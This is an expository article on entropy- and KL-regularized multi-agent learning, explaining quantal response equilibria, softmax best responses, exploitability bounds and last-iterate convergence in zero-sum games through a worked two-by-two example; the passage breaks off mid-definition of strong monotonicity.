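# Entropy- and KL-regularized learning in games and its convergence to quantal response equilibria

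## Games, equilibria and the quantal response equilibrium

In entropy- and KL-regularized learning in games, several agents learn together, and each maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, or its reward minus a penalty for straying from a fixed reference behavior. Designers add these terms in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal, partly so that the agent keeps trying all of its options. An agent alone in its environment loses a little reward as a result. With several agents, the added term also affects the other agents, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. If learning converges, it generally converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which differs from the Nash equilibrium that game theory usually treats as a game's solution. Economists introduced the quantal response equilibrium in the 1990s to describe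 players who choose with some error.

### Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. In the simplest games, all players move once, at the same time. A policy, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, assigns a probability to each action. A pure policy puts all the probability on one action. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' policies. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games don't have this restriction, so the players can do well or badly together.

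The table shows the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game with two actions per player. The column player receives the negative of each payoff.

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 2 | −1 |
| Row plays second action | −1 | 1 |

The row player wants the two actions to match and the column player wants them to differ. No pair of pure policies is stable. If both play the first action, the column player does better by switching to the second. The row player then does better by following, the column player by switching back, and the row player by following again, which returns both to the first action.

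A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. To find the equilibrium of this game, let q be the probability that the column player chooses the first action. The row player's first action then earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, and its second earns −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q. The row player has a reason to mix only when these are equal, at q = 0.4. Because the payoff table is symmetric, the same calculation gives the row player a probability of p = 0.4 on its first action. The row player's expected payoff is then 0.2, which is called the value of the game. The row player can guarantee itself this much on average, and the column player can prevent it from getting more. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game has such a value.

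Against q = 0.4, every policy earns the row player 0.2, so it gains nothing by choosing 0.4 over 0.5 or 0.9. Its choice of 0.4 matters only because the column player could exploit any other value.

Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies, so it is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, call the same quantity the Nash gap. If both players in the game above choose each action half the time, the row player earns 0.25 but could earn 0.5 by always playing its first action. The column player loses 0.25 but could lose nothing by always playing its second. Each could gain 0.25, so exploitability is 0.5.

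### Entropy, KL divergence and softmax

The entropy of a policy π measures how random it is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over actions and the logarithm is natural. An even split between two actions has entropy 0.693, the most that two actions allow, a 90–10 split has 0.325, and a pure policy has 0.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy π lies from a reference policy ρ:

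KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero only when they are equal. The divergence of the 90–10 split from the even split is 0.368, which is the even split's entropy, 0.693, minus the 90–10 split's entropy, 0.325. So with a uniform reference, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ only by a constant. The order of the two policies matters, since the divergence of the even split from the 90–10 split is 0.511.

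Softmax turns a list of payoffs q(a) into a policy that favors the better actions without committing to the best one:

π(a) = exp(q(a)/α) / Σ exp(q(b)/α).

The number α is the temperature. For two actions worth 1 and 0, softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.73 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 0.5 and more than 0.9999 at α = 0.1. Play is nearly uniform at very high temperatures and nearly an exact best response at temperatures near zero.

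Notation for the regularization weight α varies across this literature. Economists usually write softmax with a precision λ that multiplies the payoffs, so their λ is 1/α, and a large λ concentrates play on the highest-payoff actions. Papers on agents for the board game Diplomacy use λ for α itself, the weight on the KL penalty, so a large λ keeps play close to the reference. Many machine learning papers write τ for α.

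### Equilibrium among players who err

Models of random choice came to economics from psychology. Experimenters asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, and found that they erred mostly when the difference was small. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with probability proportional to its strength. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two defects of this rule for games, neither of which softmax has. The rule fails when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes the choice probabilities, even though it has no strategic meaning.

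McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this kind of choice to games. Their definition, which Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) restate compactly in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, adds a random error with mean zero to each action's expected payoff given the other players' policies. The player then picks the action with the highest total. To someone who cannot see the errors, the choice looks random. The player will often choose an action whose expected payoff is slightly below the best one, but rarely an action whose expected payoff is far below it. The function from expected payoffs to choice probabilities is the player's quantal response function.

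The shape of that function depends on the distribution of the errors. If they are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution with scale α, the function is exactly softmax, which economists call the logit form. The case of two actions shows why. If the first action's payoff is higher by x, the player picks it unless the second action's error exceeds the first's by more than x. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, so the player picks the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/α)), which is the softmax formula for two actions.

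McKelvey and Palfrey assume that each player has correct beliefs about the others' play, so every player responds, with error, to the others' actual error-prone policies. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is therefore a fixed point, meaning a set of policies whose expected payoffs, when put through the quantal response functions, give back the same policies.

In the two-by-two game above, the row player's first action beats its second by 5q − 2, and the column player's first action beats its second by 2 − 5p. At temperature 1 a logit QRE must satisfy

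p = 1/(1 + exp(2 − 5q)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(5p − 2)).

The Nash policies do not reproduce themselves under softmax. At q = 0.4 the row player is indifferent, so softmax gives each action probability 0.5 instead of the Nash probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The pair that does reproduce itself is roughly p = 0.489 and q = 0.391.

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one QRE. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the policies, and softmax varies continuously with the payoffs, so the whole map sends the set of possible policies continuously into itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex, so the map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. In the two-by-two game, computing the column player's response to p and then the row player's response to that gives a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, whose graph must cross the diagonal. The function falls as p rises, so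 its graph crosses only once. Other games can have several QREs.

A logit QRE can assign positive probability to actions that are never best. Goeree and colleagues work through a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 7 each, two defectors earn 4 each, and a lone defector earns 12 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so neither player cooperates at the Nash equilibrium. In the logit QRE at a temperature of 2.5, each player cooperates about 16 percent of the time.

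How much QRE restricts behavior depends on which errors are allowed. Haile and colleagues proved that if the errors for a player's different actions may have different distributions or depend on one another, then any behavior that gives every action positive probability is a QRE of any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that economists almost always assume independent and identically distributed errors, and that this assumption does restrict behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, it keeps the probability of cooperation below one half. The dispute is about fitting the model to human data, where nobody observes the errors. It matters less for artificial learners, because the designer chooses the bonus and sets α in advance, so there is no error distribution to fit.

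### Why learning might lead to equilibrium

Reasoning alone is a weak basis for expecting players to reach an equilibrium. As Fudenberg and Levine explain in *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), rational players who know each other to be rational may still hold mismatched expectations, especially in a game with several equilibria. An older idea is that players can reach equilibrium through ordinary adjustment instead. In *Whither Game Theory?* (2016), Fudenberg and Levine give the example of rush-hour traffic. Commuters choose routes by trying alternatives, not by reasoning about the rationality of millions of other drivers. When no other route saves time, the traffic is in Nash equilibrium. Laboratory evidence also supports this idea, since first-round play seldom resembles equilibrium but often moves toward it with repetition.

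The argument does not establish whether adjustment converges or, if it does, to which equilibrium. In the two-by-two game at temperature 1, suppose each player in turn switches to the softmax response to the other's latest policy. If the row player starts at 0.50, its probability of playing the first action runs 0.50, 0.47, 0.51, 0.45, 0.54, with widening swings around the equilibrium at 0.489.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response to it. These frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but even when the frequencies converge, actual play may look nothing like the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine describe an example that Fudenberg and David Kreps devised in 1993. Two players earn 1 each if their actions differ and nothing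 if they match, and each starts out believing that the other is slightly more likely to play B. Both therefore play A. Each then thinks the other is more likely to play A, so both play B, and they keep switching at the same time forever. Each action's frequency approaches one half, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but both players earn zero in every round instead of the equilibrium average of 0.5.

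The trouble arises because a tiny change in beliefs can flip the best response from one action to another. Fudenberg and Kreps removed this jump by adding random shocks to the payoffs, so that choice probabilities change smoothly with beliefs. This is called smooth, or stochastic, fictitious play. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) studied a version that applies the softmax rule to each action's payoff against the opponents' past frequencies of play. They showed that a player using it earns nearly as much as the best reply to those frequencies would have earned, whatever the opponents do.

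Smoothing also changes where learning can settle. If beliefs in smooth fictitious play stop moving, they match the frequencies of actual play, which is itself a smoothed response to those beliefs. Each player is then responding smoothly to the others' real policies, so the resting point is a QRE. Fudenberg and Kreps called such a point a Nash distribution, but the name quantal response equilibrium replaced it after McKelvey and Palfrey's paper. QREs approach Nash equilibria only as the temperature goes to zero, and some Nash equilibria are not limits of QREs, including some in which a player uses an action that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved convergence for several classes of games, including zero-sum games, and warned that it fails in others.

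### From random errors to entropy bonuses

A reinforcement learner with an entropy bonus randomizes because randomizing earns the bonus, not because it makes mistakes in McKelvey and Palfrey's sense. The logit formula also describes this kind of player, who deliberately chooses a probability distribution to maximize expected payoff plus α times the distribution's entropy. Hofbauer and Sandholm went beyond the logit case and showed that for any smoothly distributed payoff shocks with positive density everywhere, some fixed penalty on the policy produces the same choice probabilities. However, some penalties produce choice probabilities that no distribution of shocks can produce. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) studies large populations of players and does not model errors. It defines a regularized equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game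 whose payoffs include the penalty, and shows that fictitious play with regularized best responses can come to rest only at such equilibria.

In Fudenberg and Levine's account of smooth fictitious play, a player knows its own payoff table and sees what its opponent did, whereas a reinforcement learner typically sees only the reward for its own action. Faizal and colleagues analyze learners with only this more limited information. Each learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value, updates the estimate for the action it just played using the payoff it received, and moves its policy a small step toward the softmax of the estimates. The update is a simple form of temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The entropy term keeps every action in use, so every estimate continues to be updated.

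In multi-step tasks, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the entropy bonus at every step and computes long-run values with an update rule called the soft Bellman operator. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs this operator with the QRE in a dictionary of terms shared by reinforcement learning and game theory. The pairing is easy to check in a one-move game. When agents that maximize reward plus α times entropy stop changing their policies, each agent's policy is the softmax of payoffs that depend on the other agents' softmax policies, so the policies form a logit QRE at temperature α.

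## How an entropy bonus or KL penalty moves the equilibrium

The softmax formula for each player's best response follows from an entropy bonus in a few lines of algebra. The same derivation works for a KL penalty toward any reference policy, and the entropy bonus is the special case where the reference is uniform. The best-response formulas then determine the equilibrium and limit how far it can be from a Nash equilibrium.

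### The best response under a KL penalty

Take one player and hold the other players' policies fixed, so that each action a has a fixed expected payoff q(a). The player has a reference policy ρ, which for now gives every action some probability, and a temperature α. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence of π from ρ.

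Suppose the player moves a tiny amount of probability ε from action b to action a. Its expected reward changes by ε(q(a) − q(b)). Its penalty changes by αε times the difference between log(π(a)/ρ(a)) and log(π(b)/ρ(b)). At the best policy no such shift can help in either direction, so the two changes must be equal. This means that the quantity

q(a) − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) = c

has the same value c for every action. Solving for π(a) gives ρ(a) exp((q(a) − c)/α), and because the probabilities must sum to one,

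π(a) = ρ(a) exp(q(a)/α) / Σ ρ(b) exp(q(b)/α).

No action ends up with probability zero, because the penalty falls infinitely steeply as an action's probability rises from zero. The objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum.

The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds:

π(a)/π(b) = (ρ(a)/ρ(b)) · exp((q(a) − q(b))/α).

The player starts from the reference's odds and multiplies them by a factor that depends on the payoff difference and α. For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the reference gives the better one probability 0.1. At α = 1 the factor is 2.72, which raises that probability to 0.23. It rises to 0.45 at α = 0.5 and to more than 0.999 at α = 0.1. With a uniform reference, the better action would already get probability 0.73 at α = 1.

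If the reference is uniform over n actions, ρ(a) = 1/n cancels from the top and bottom of the formula, which leaves softmax, the best response under an entropy bonus.

Averaging the equation that defines c over π shows that c is also the highest value the objective can reach. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, the highest value is α log Σ exp(q(a)/α). Garrido-Merchán points out that this value can mislead anyone monitoring it during training. With three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0, it falls from 1.68 to 1.0007 as the temperature α falls from 1 to 0.1. It falls because the bonus shrinks, even though the policy's expected reward rises from 0.66 to 0.997. For the same reason, he recommends computing exploitability from the original payoffs, without the bonus.

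### From one player to an equilibrium

Each player can have its own reference policy and penalty. A player's penalty depends only on its own policy, so its best response to the other players always has the form above. The policies form a regularized equilibrium when each player's policy equals its best response to the others. This equilibrium is the logit QRE if the references are uniform, and a reference-weighted version of the QRE otherwise.

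*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) allows each player a different temperature in the uniform case. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note that their QRE results in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* also apply to KL penalties toward a non-uniform policy. *Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) derives a related logit rule for games in which one player moves after the other, where each player has their own temperature and a prior over their actions.

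At a Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes between two actions must expect the same payoff from both. At a regularized equilibrium, the expected payoffs are equal only if the player's policy gives the two actions the same odds as its reference policy does. If the odds differ, the other players' policies must make one action pay more than the other.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the regularized equilibrium is unique. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) note this for the entropy case in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*.

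1. Subtracting the opponent's bonus from a player's payoff doesn't change what that player wants to do, and it makes the game with bonuses zero-sum again.
2. In a zero-sum game, a player's policy from one equilibrium is a best response to the opponent's policy from any other equilibrium. Here each player has only one best response, so there can't be two different equilibria.

A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. If every payoff is zero, for example, any pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, but the only regularized equilibrium is the pair of reference policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) states that the regularized equilibrium is also unique in zero-sum games with many players on a network, where each player's payoff is a sum over its interactions with its neighbors.

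### The shift in the two-by-two game

In the two-by-two game from the previous section, the first action beats the second by 5q − 2 for the row player and by 2 − 5p for the column player, where p and q are again the row and column players' first-action probabilities, both 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. With entropy bonuses, the odds formula requires

5q − 2 = α log(p/(1 − p)) and 2 − 5p = α log(q/(1 − q)).

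Solving the first equation for q and the second for p gives

q = 0.4 + (α/5) log(p/(1 − p)) and p = 0.4 − (α/5) log(q/(1 − q)).

The logarithm in the expression for q comes from the row player's bonus, and the one in the expression for p comes from the column player's bonus, so each player's bonus moves the other player away from its Nash policy. If only the row player has a bonus, with α = 1, p stays at exactly 0.4 and q moves to 0.319. The bonus gives the row player an incentive to move closer to an even split, but the column player would exploit that move. In equilibrium, the column player instead chooses its first action less often, which lowers the payoff of the row player's first action just enough that the row player has no incentive to move from 0.4.

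The table shows the equilibrium for several settings. Both references are uniform except in the last row, where the row player's reference puts 0.9 on its first action and 0.1 on its second. Each figure is rounded separately.

| Setting | p | q | Row's expected payoff | Row could gain | Column could gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
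| α = 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.200 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.199 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| α = 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.173 | 0.195 |
| α = 1, row's reference (0.9, 0.1) | 0.731 | 0.160 | −0.196 | 0.875 | 0.266 | 1.141 |

At α = 1 with uniform references, the row player mixes almost evenly. The column player then loses only 0.02 on average when it plays its second action, but 0.47 when it plays its first. It still plays the first action 39 percent of the time, which accounts for most of the exploitability. At α = 0.2, both players are closer to indifference, and exploitability falls to about a third of its value at α = 1.

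An entropy bonus doesn't always make equilibrium play more random. The column player's Nash policy plays its first action with probability 0.4. At temperature α = 0.2 this probability is 0.387, which is further from an even split, and it is below 0.4 at every positive temperature up to about 1.23. The bonus makes each player's response to a fixed opponent more random, but it also changes the opponent's policy, and here the second effect is larger for the column player.

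Expected payoffs move much less than policies when the references are uniform. In this game the row player's expected payoff is 0.2 + 5(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4), so it equals the game's value whenever either player is at its Nash policy. When both policies shift slightly from Nash, the size of the loss is five times the product of the two small shifts.

The skewed reference produces a much larger loss. If the column player stayed at q = 0.4, the row player would be indifferent between its actions, so it would copy its reference, play the first action 90 percent of the time and still earn 0.2. A column player that responds exploits this tilt by playing its second action 84 percent of the time. The row player's first action then earns −0.52 and its second earns 0.68. This difference lowers the row player's probability of playing the first action from 0.9 to only 0.731, and its expected payoff falls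 from 0.2 to −0.196. The row player's KL penalty at this policy is only 0.11, so the size of the penalty is a poor guide to the loss in reward.

### How much a player could gain by deviating

A regularized equilibrium can't be arbitrarily exploitable if every action has positive probability in the references. Let π be one player's policy at such an equilibrium. If the player switched to action a for certain, its KL divergence from the reference would be log(1/ρ(a)). The player is already using its best policy once the penalty is included, so

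q(a) − α log(1/ρ(a)) ≤ Σ π(b) q(b) − α KL(π‖ρ).

Rearranging gives the gain in original reward from switching to a:

q(a) − Σ π(b) q(b) ≤ α log(1/ρ(a)) − α KL(π‖ρ) ≤ α log(1/ρ(a)).

The last step holds because KL divergence is never negative. With a uniform reference over n actions, the bound is α log n for every action. No mixed policy can earn more than the best single action, so α log n also bounds the gain from any deviation. The proof assumes nothing about the other players except that their policies stay fixed, so it applies to any number of players and any payoffs.

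*Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) states the same bound in terms of ε-Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. A QRE is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε ≥ α log n, where n is the largest number of actions any player has. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) obtains a bound of this form for the resting point of a particular learning process and adds that lowering the temperature tightens the bound but can make the resting point unstable.

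In practice, learners stop slightly short of the QRE. For this case, Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, bound exploitability by the sum of two terms. The first is α times the logarithm of the product of the players' action counts. The second grows with a measure of how far the policies are from satisfying the QRE conditions and is zero at an exact QRE. The bound lets them search for approximate Nash equilibria by minimizing that measure, which they can estimate without bias from sampled play.

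In the running game each player has two actions, so exploitability is at most 2α log 2, or 1.386α. At α = 1 this bound is 1.386 and the actual exploitability is 0.195. At α = 0.2 the bound is 0.277 and the actual exploitability is 0.063. With the skewed reference, the bound on the row player's gain from switching to its second action is log 10, or 2.303, and the actual gain is 0.875. The bound holds in each case, but in the uniform cases it is several times larger than the actual exploitability.

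The bound is loose mostly because its proof drops terms. Since the best-response formula holds with equality, the exact gain from switching to action a is α[log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − KL(π‖ρ)]. With a uniform reference this becomes α[log π(a) + H(π)], and Hussain and colleagues use its largest value over actions as their measure of distance from Nash. For the column player at α = 1, whose more likely action has probability 0.609, it gives −0.496 + 0.669 = 0.173, as in the table. With two actions, the expression is at most 0.278α for any policy, so the general bound of 0.693α is at least 2.5 times the exact gain.

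Any general bound on the payoff lost to an entropy bonus must grow with the logarithm of the number of actions. Suppose one action is worth α log(n − 1) more than each of the other n − 1 actions, which all have equal value. Softmax makes the best action n − 1 times as likely as each of the others, so the player chooses it only half the time. The expected loss is therefore (α/2) log(n − 1), which keeps growing with n.

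Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* that, in two-player zero-sum games where the players have M and N actions, the worst-case exploitability of the QRE lies between two constant multiples of α(log M + log N). The simple upper bound above therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Their proof splits the problem into two single-player problems, each about how tightly a softmax distribution concentrates on good actions, similar to the example in the previous paragraph.

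A worst-case rate gives only an upper bound on exploitability in a particular game. In the running game, exploitability is about 0.32α when the temperature is low. In other games, it can fall much faster than α. For example, if one action is better than all the others by a fixed amount g whatever the other players do, the probability of each inferior action is at most exp(−g/α), which shrinks faster than any power of α as α approaches 0.

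Games with continuous actions, such as choosing a price or a position, have infinitely many actions, so α log n gives no bound. Nguyen and colleagues find that when payoffs are smooth and the Nash equilibrium puts its probability on a few well-separated points, exploitability at low temperatures is approximately α(d₁ + d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the two players' action spaces. The one-half can be derived from a quadratic payoff. If the payoff falls off as kx²/2 near its peak, softmax produces a normal distribution with variance α/k. The average loss is k/2 times this variance, or α/2 per dimension, regardless of how sharp the peak is. For less smooth payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that differ by a logarithmic factor, and they leave open which is correct.

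A designer can use these results to choose an α small enough for a given accuracy. At an exact QRE of a two-player zero-sum game with M and N actions, setting α = ε/(log M + log N) keeps exploitability below ε. Cen and colleagues use a quarter of this value to leave room for the error from stopping their algorithm early. For exploitability below 0.01 in the running game, the general formula gives α = 0.007, although about 0.03 would be enough.

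Low exploitability doesn't guarantee that the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that an ε-Nash equilibrium can be far from every exact one, and that its payoffs can differ from every equilibrium payoff by much more than ε. The α log n bound applies only to what a player could gain by changing its own policy.

### Excluded, unlikely and dominated actions

If the reference policy gives an action probability zero, any policy that uses the action has infinite KL divergence from the reference. The best-response formula then also gives the action probability zero, however high its payoff. The bound on a player's gain, α log(1/ρ(a)), is infinite for such an action, so it doesn't restrict how much the player could gain by switching to it.

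In the running game, suppose the row player's reference puts all its probability on the first action. The row player then always plays that action. At α = 1, the column player plays its first action only 4.7 percent of the time, and the row player earns −0.86, although switching to its second action would earn it 0.91. As the temperature α approaches zero, the row player's payoff falls to −1 because the column player always plays its second action in the limit. The row player would get the same payoff in a game without its second action.

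An action with a small but positive probability in the reference can still become likely if its payoff advantage is large enough relative to α. If a player's payoffs differ by at most R, the formula keeps the action's probability between ρ(a) exp(−R/α) and ρ(a) exp(R/α). With R = 1 and α = 0.1, an action with a reference probability of one in a million gets a probability of at most 2.2 percent, even if it is by far the best. At α = 0.05 the upper limit exceeds one, so it no longer restricts the policy.

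With an entropy bonus, every action, however bad, keeps a probability of at least exp(−R/α)/n. Gemp and colleagues rely on this because their method works only when every action has positive probability at the equilibrium. Many Nash equilibria, including those in pure policies, give some actions zero probability, but the QREs that approximate them do not.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, lowering α from 2.5 to 1 cuts each player's probability of cooperating from 16 percent to 1.8 percent, though it stays above zero at any positive α. A KL penalty toward a cooperative reference policy can raise that probability. If both players' reference policies cooperate 90 percent of the time, each player cooperates about 59 percent of the time at α = 2.5, which is above the ceiling of one half that applies with a uniform reference. Both players then earn about 6.0 on average, compared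 with 4 at the Nash equilibrium. The penalty therefore helps both players here, whereas in the zero-sum game the same kind of penalty took away the row player's advantage.

Under an entropy bonus, bad actions also affect the equilibrium just by being available. Garrido-Merchán observes that a designer can remove a strictly dominated action, one that always gives a lower payoff than some alternative policy, without changing any agent's optimal policy. This no longer holds with an entropy bonus, because the agent played the removed action with positive probability and the other players were responding to it.

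Listing the same action twice has a similar effect. Suppose the row player in the running game has two identical copies of its first action. The Nash equilibrium is unchanged, with a total probability of 0.4 on the two copies. But the entropy bonus counts the copies as separate actions, so it is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference of two-thirds on the first action and one-third on the second. At α = 1, the total probability of the first action rises from 0.489 to 0.560, the column player's q falls from 0.391 to 0.310, and the row player's expected payoff falls from 0.196 to 0.128. With a KL penalty, a designer can avoid this by splitting the original action's reference probability between the copies.

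### The scale of the rewards

Payoffs enter the equilibrium equations only after division by α, as the QRE equations in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) show. Multiplying every reward by 5 therefore has the same effect on the policies as dividing α by 5. In the running game with α = 1, multiplying all payoffs by 5 moves the equilibrium from (0.489, 0.391) to (0.418, 0.387), the same pair as at α = 0.2 with the original payoffs. The Nash equilibrium stays at (0.4, 0.4) because it doesn't depend on the units of reward.

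The effect of a given temperature α therefore depends on the size of the rewards. A temperature of 0.1 is a weak penalty if a win is worth 100 and a strong one if a win is worth 0.1. To keep the same equilibrium after a change of units, the designer has to multiply α by the same factor as the rewards. The speed of learning can also depend on the ratio of rewards to α. For the algorithms that Cen and colleagues study, the number of steps needed to approach the QRE depends on the largest payoff divided by α, apart from logarithmic factors.

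Under a uniform reference, the log odds between two actions equal their payoff difference divided by the temperature α, so someone who sees only the policies can't tell a player with large rewards and a high temperature from one with small rewards and a low temperature.

Rescaling one player's rewards has the same effect as changing that player's temperature alone. In the running game, this mostly changes the opponent's strategy, because each player's temperature enters the expression for the other player's probability. If the row player's rewards become very large while the column player's stay the same, the row player's bonus becomes negligible. The column player's q then returns to 0.4, but the row player's p stays away from its Nash value. When the column player's temperature is 1, p is about 0.48.

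## Convergence in two-player zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, learners penalized for deviating from a fixed reference policy converge to their regularized equilibrium under several simple update rules. Without that penalty, learners using the most basic of these rules circle the Nash equilibrium or move away from it.

### Penalizing change and penalizing distance from a reference

Many reinforcement learning algorithms contain a KL penalty that involves no fixed reference. It penalizes the new policy for differing from the one the player held just before the update. Mirror descent, a standard optimization method, is a simple case. If a player holds policy π_t at step t, and action a has expected payoff q_t(a) against the opponent's current policy, the next policy maximizes

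Σ π(a) q_t(a) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The number η is the step size. Trust region methods in reinforcement learning limit each update in a similar way. The objective has the same form as the best-response problem in the previous section, with π_t in place of the reference and 1/η in place of α, so the solution is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) exp(η q_t(a)),

where ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. This rule is known as multiplicative weights.

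Each update multiplies the odds between two actions by exp(η × their payoff difference). If both actions have positive probability, their odds stop changing only when their payoffs are equal, which is the condition for mixing at a Nash equilibrium. This condition doesn't depend on the step size η, so penalizing changes to the policy affects how fast it moves and whether it converges, but not the equilibrium itself.

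A penalty for deviating from a fixed reference policy ρ changes the objective. Because this penalty still applies when the policy stops changing, it shifts the fixed point from the Nash equilibrium to the regularized equilibrium. An algorithm can also penalize deviation from its previous policy. The weight α on the reference penalty then determines where play can converge, and the step size η determines how quickly the policy moves.

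### Cycling without a reference penalty

In the running game, the row player's first action has an expected payoff 5q − 2 higher than the second. The corresponding difference for the column player is 2 − 5p, and the Nash equilibrium is p = q = 0.4. At each step, multiplicative weights adds η(5q − 2) to the log odds x = log(p/(1 − p)) and η(2 − 5p) to the log odds y = log(q/(1 − q)).

With very small steps, this becomes a smooth motion with dx/dt = 5q − 2 and dy/dt = 2 − 5p. Let D be the KL divergence of the current policies from the Nash policies, KL(p\*‖p) + KL(q\*‖q), with p\* = q\* = 0.4. A short calculation shows that KL(p\*‖p) changes at the rate (p − p\*) dx/dt, and the same holds for the column player. Therefore

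dD/dt = (p − 0.4)(5q − 2) + (q − 0.4)(2 − 5p) = 0,

because the first product is 5(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4) and the second is its negative. Whatever brings one player closer to equilibrium takes the other equally far from it. D never changes, so play goes around a closed loop forever.

Finite steps make this worse because every multiplicative-weights step increases D unless play is already at the equilibrium. D is a convex function of the log odds, so each loop encloses a convex region, and a straight step tangent to the loop ends outside it. With η = 0.25, (p, q) moves from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.31, 0.23) after 10 steps and (0.40, 0.69) after 20. It completes its first lap after about 23 steps, at (0.66, 0.61), more than twice as far from the equilibrium as it began.

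Plain gradient play has the same problem. If each player changes its probability by η times the slope of its payoff, the row player moves by 5η(q − 0.4) and the column player by −5η(p − 0.4). This joint move is at a right angle to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras each step multiplies the point's distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 25η²), until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

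*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when players draw actions at random and learn from the results, play concentrates around deterministic pairs of actions. This happens even in games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where the Nash equilibrium is mixed.

Averaging the policies over time gives a better approximation to Nash. Since x accumulates the payoff differences, the average of q over T steps differs from 0.4 by exactly (x_T − x_0)/(5ηT), and a similar formula holds for p. Over the 23 steps of the first lap, the average pair is (0.384, 0.423), which is close to Nash even though current play is moving away from it. According to Cen and colleagues, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved a general result of this kind in 1999, showing that the exploitability of the average policies falls in proportion to 1/√T.

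Averages are less useful when the policy is a neural network. Averaging the weights of many networks doesn't average their policies, and storing every past network takes a lot of memory. A designer would rather use the final network, which requires last-iterate convergence.

### How a reference penalty pulls play in

Now give both players an entropy bonus, which is the same as a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. The smooth motion becomes

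dx/dt = 5q − 2 − αx and dy/dt = 2 − 5p − αy.

The new terms pull the log odds toward zero, where both actions are equally likely. Let p\*, q\*, x\* and y\* now stand for the values at the QRE, where both right-hand sides are zero, and measure D from there. The payoff terms cancel as before, which leaves

dD/dt = −α[(p − p\*)(x − x\*) + (q − q\*)(y − y\*)].

A player's log odds rise with its probability, so both products are positive away from the QRE and D keeps falling. The first product equals KL(p\*‖p) + KL(p‖p\*), and the second has the same form. D therefore falls at a rate of at least αD, so it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt).

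The technical name for this property is strong monotonicity. Let G(z) list, for a pair of policies z, the direction in which each player's regularized payoff falls fastest. G is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and any two pairs z and z′,

⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²,

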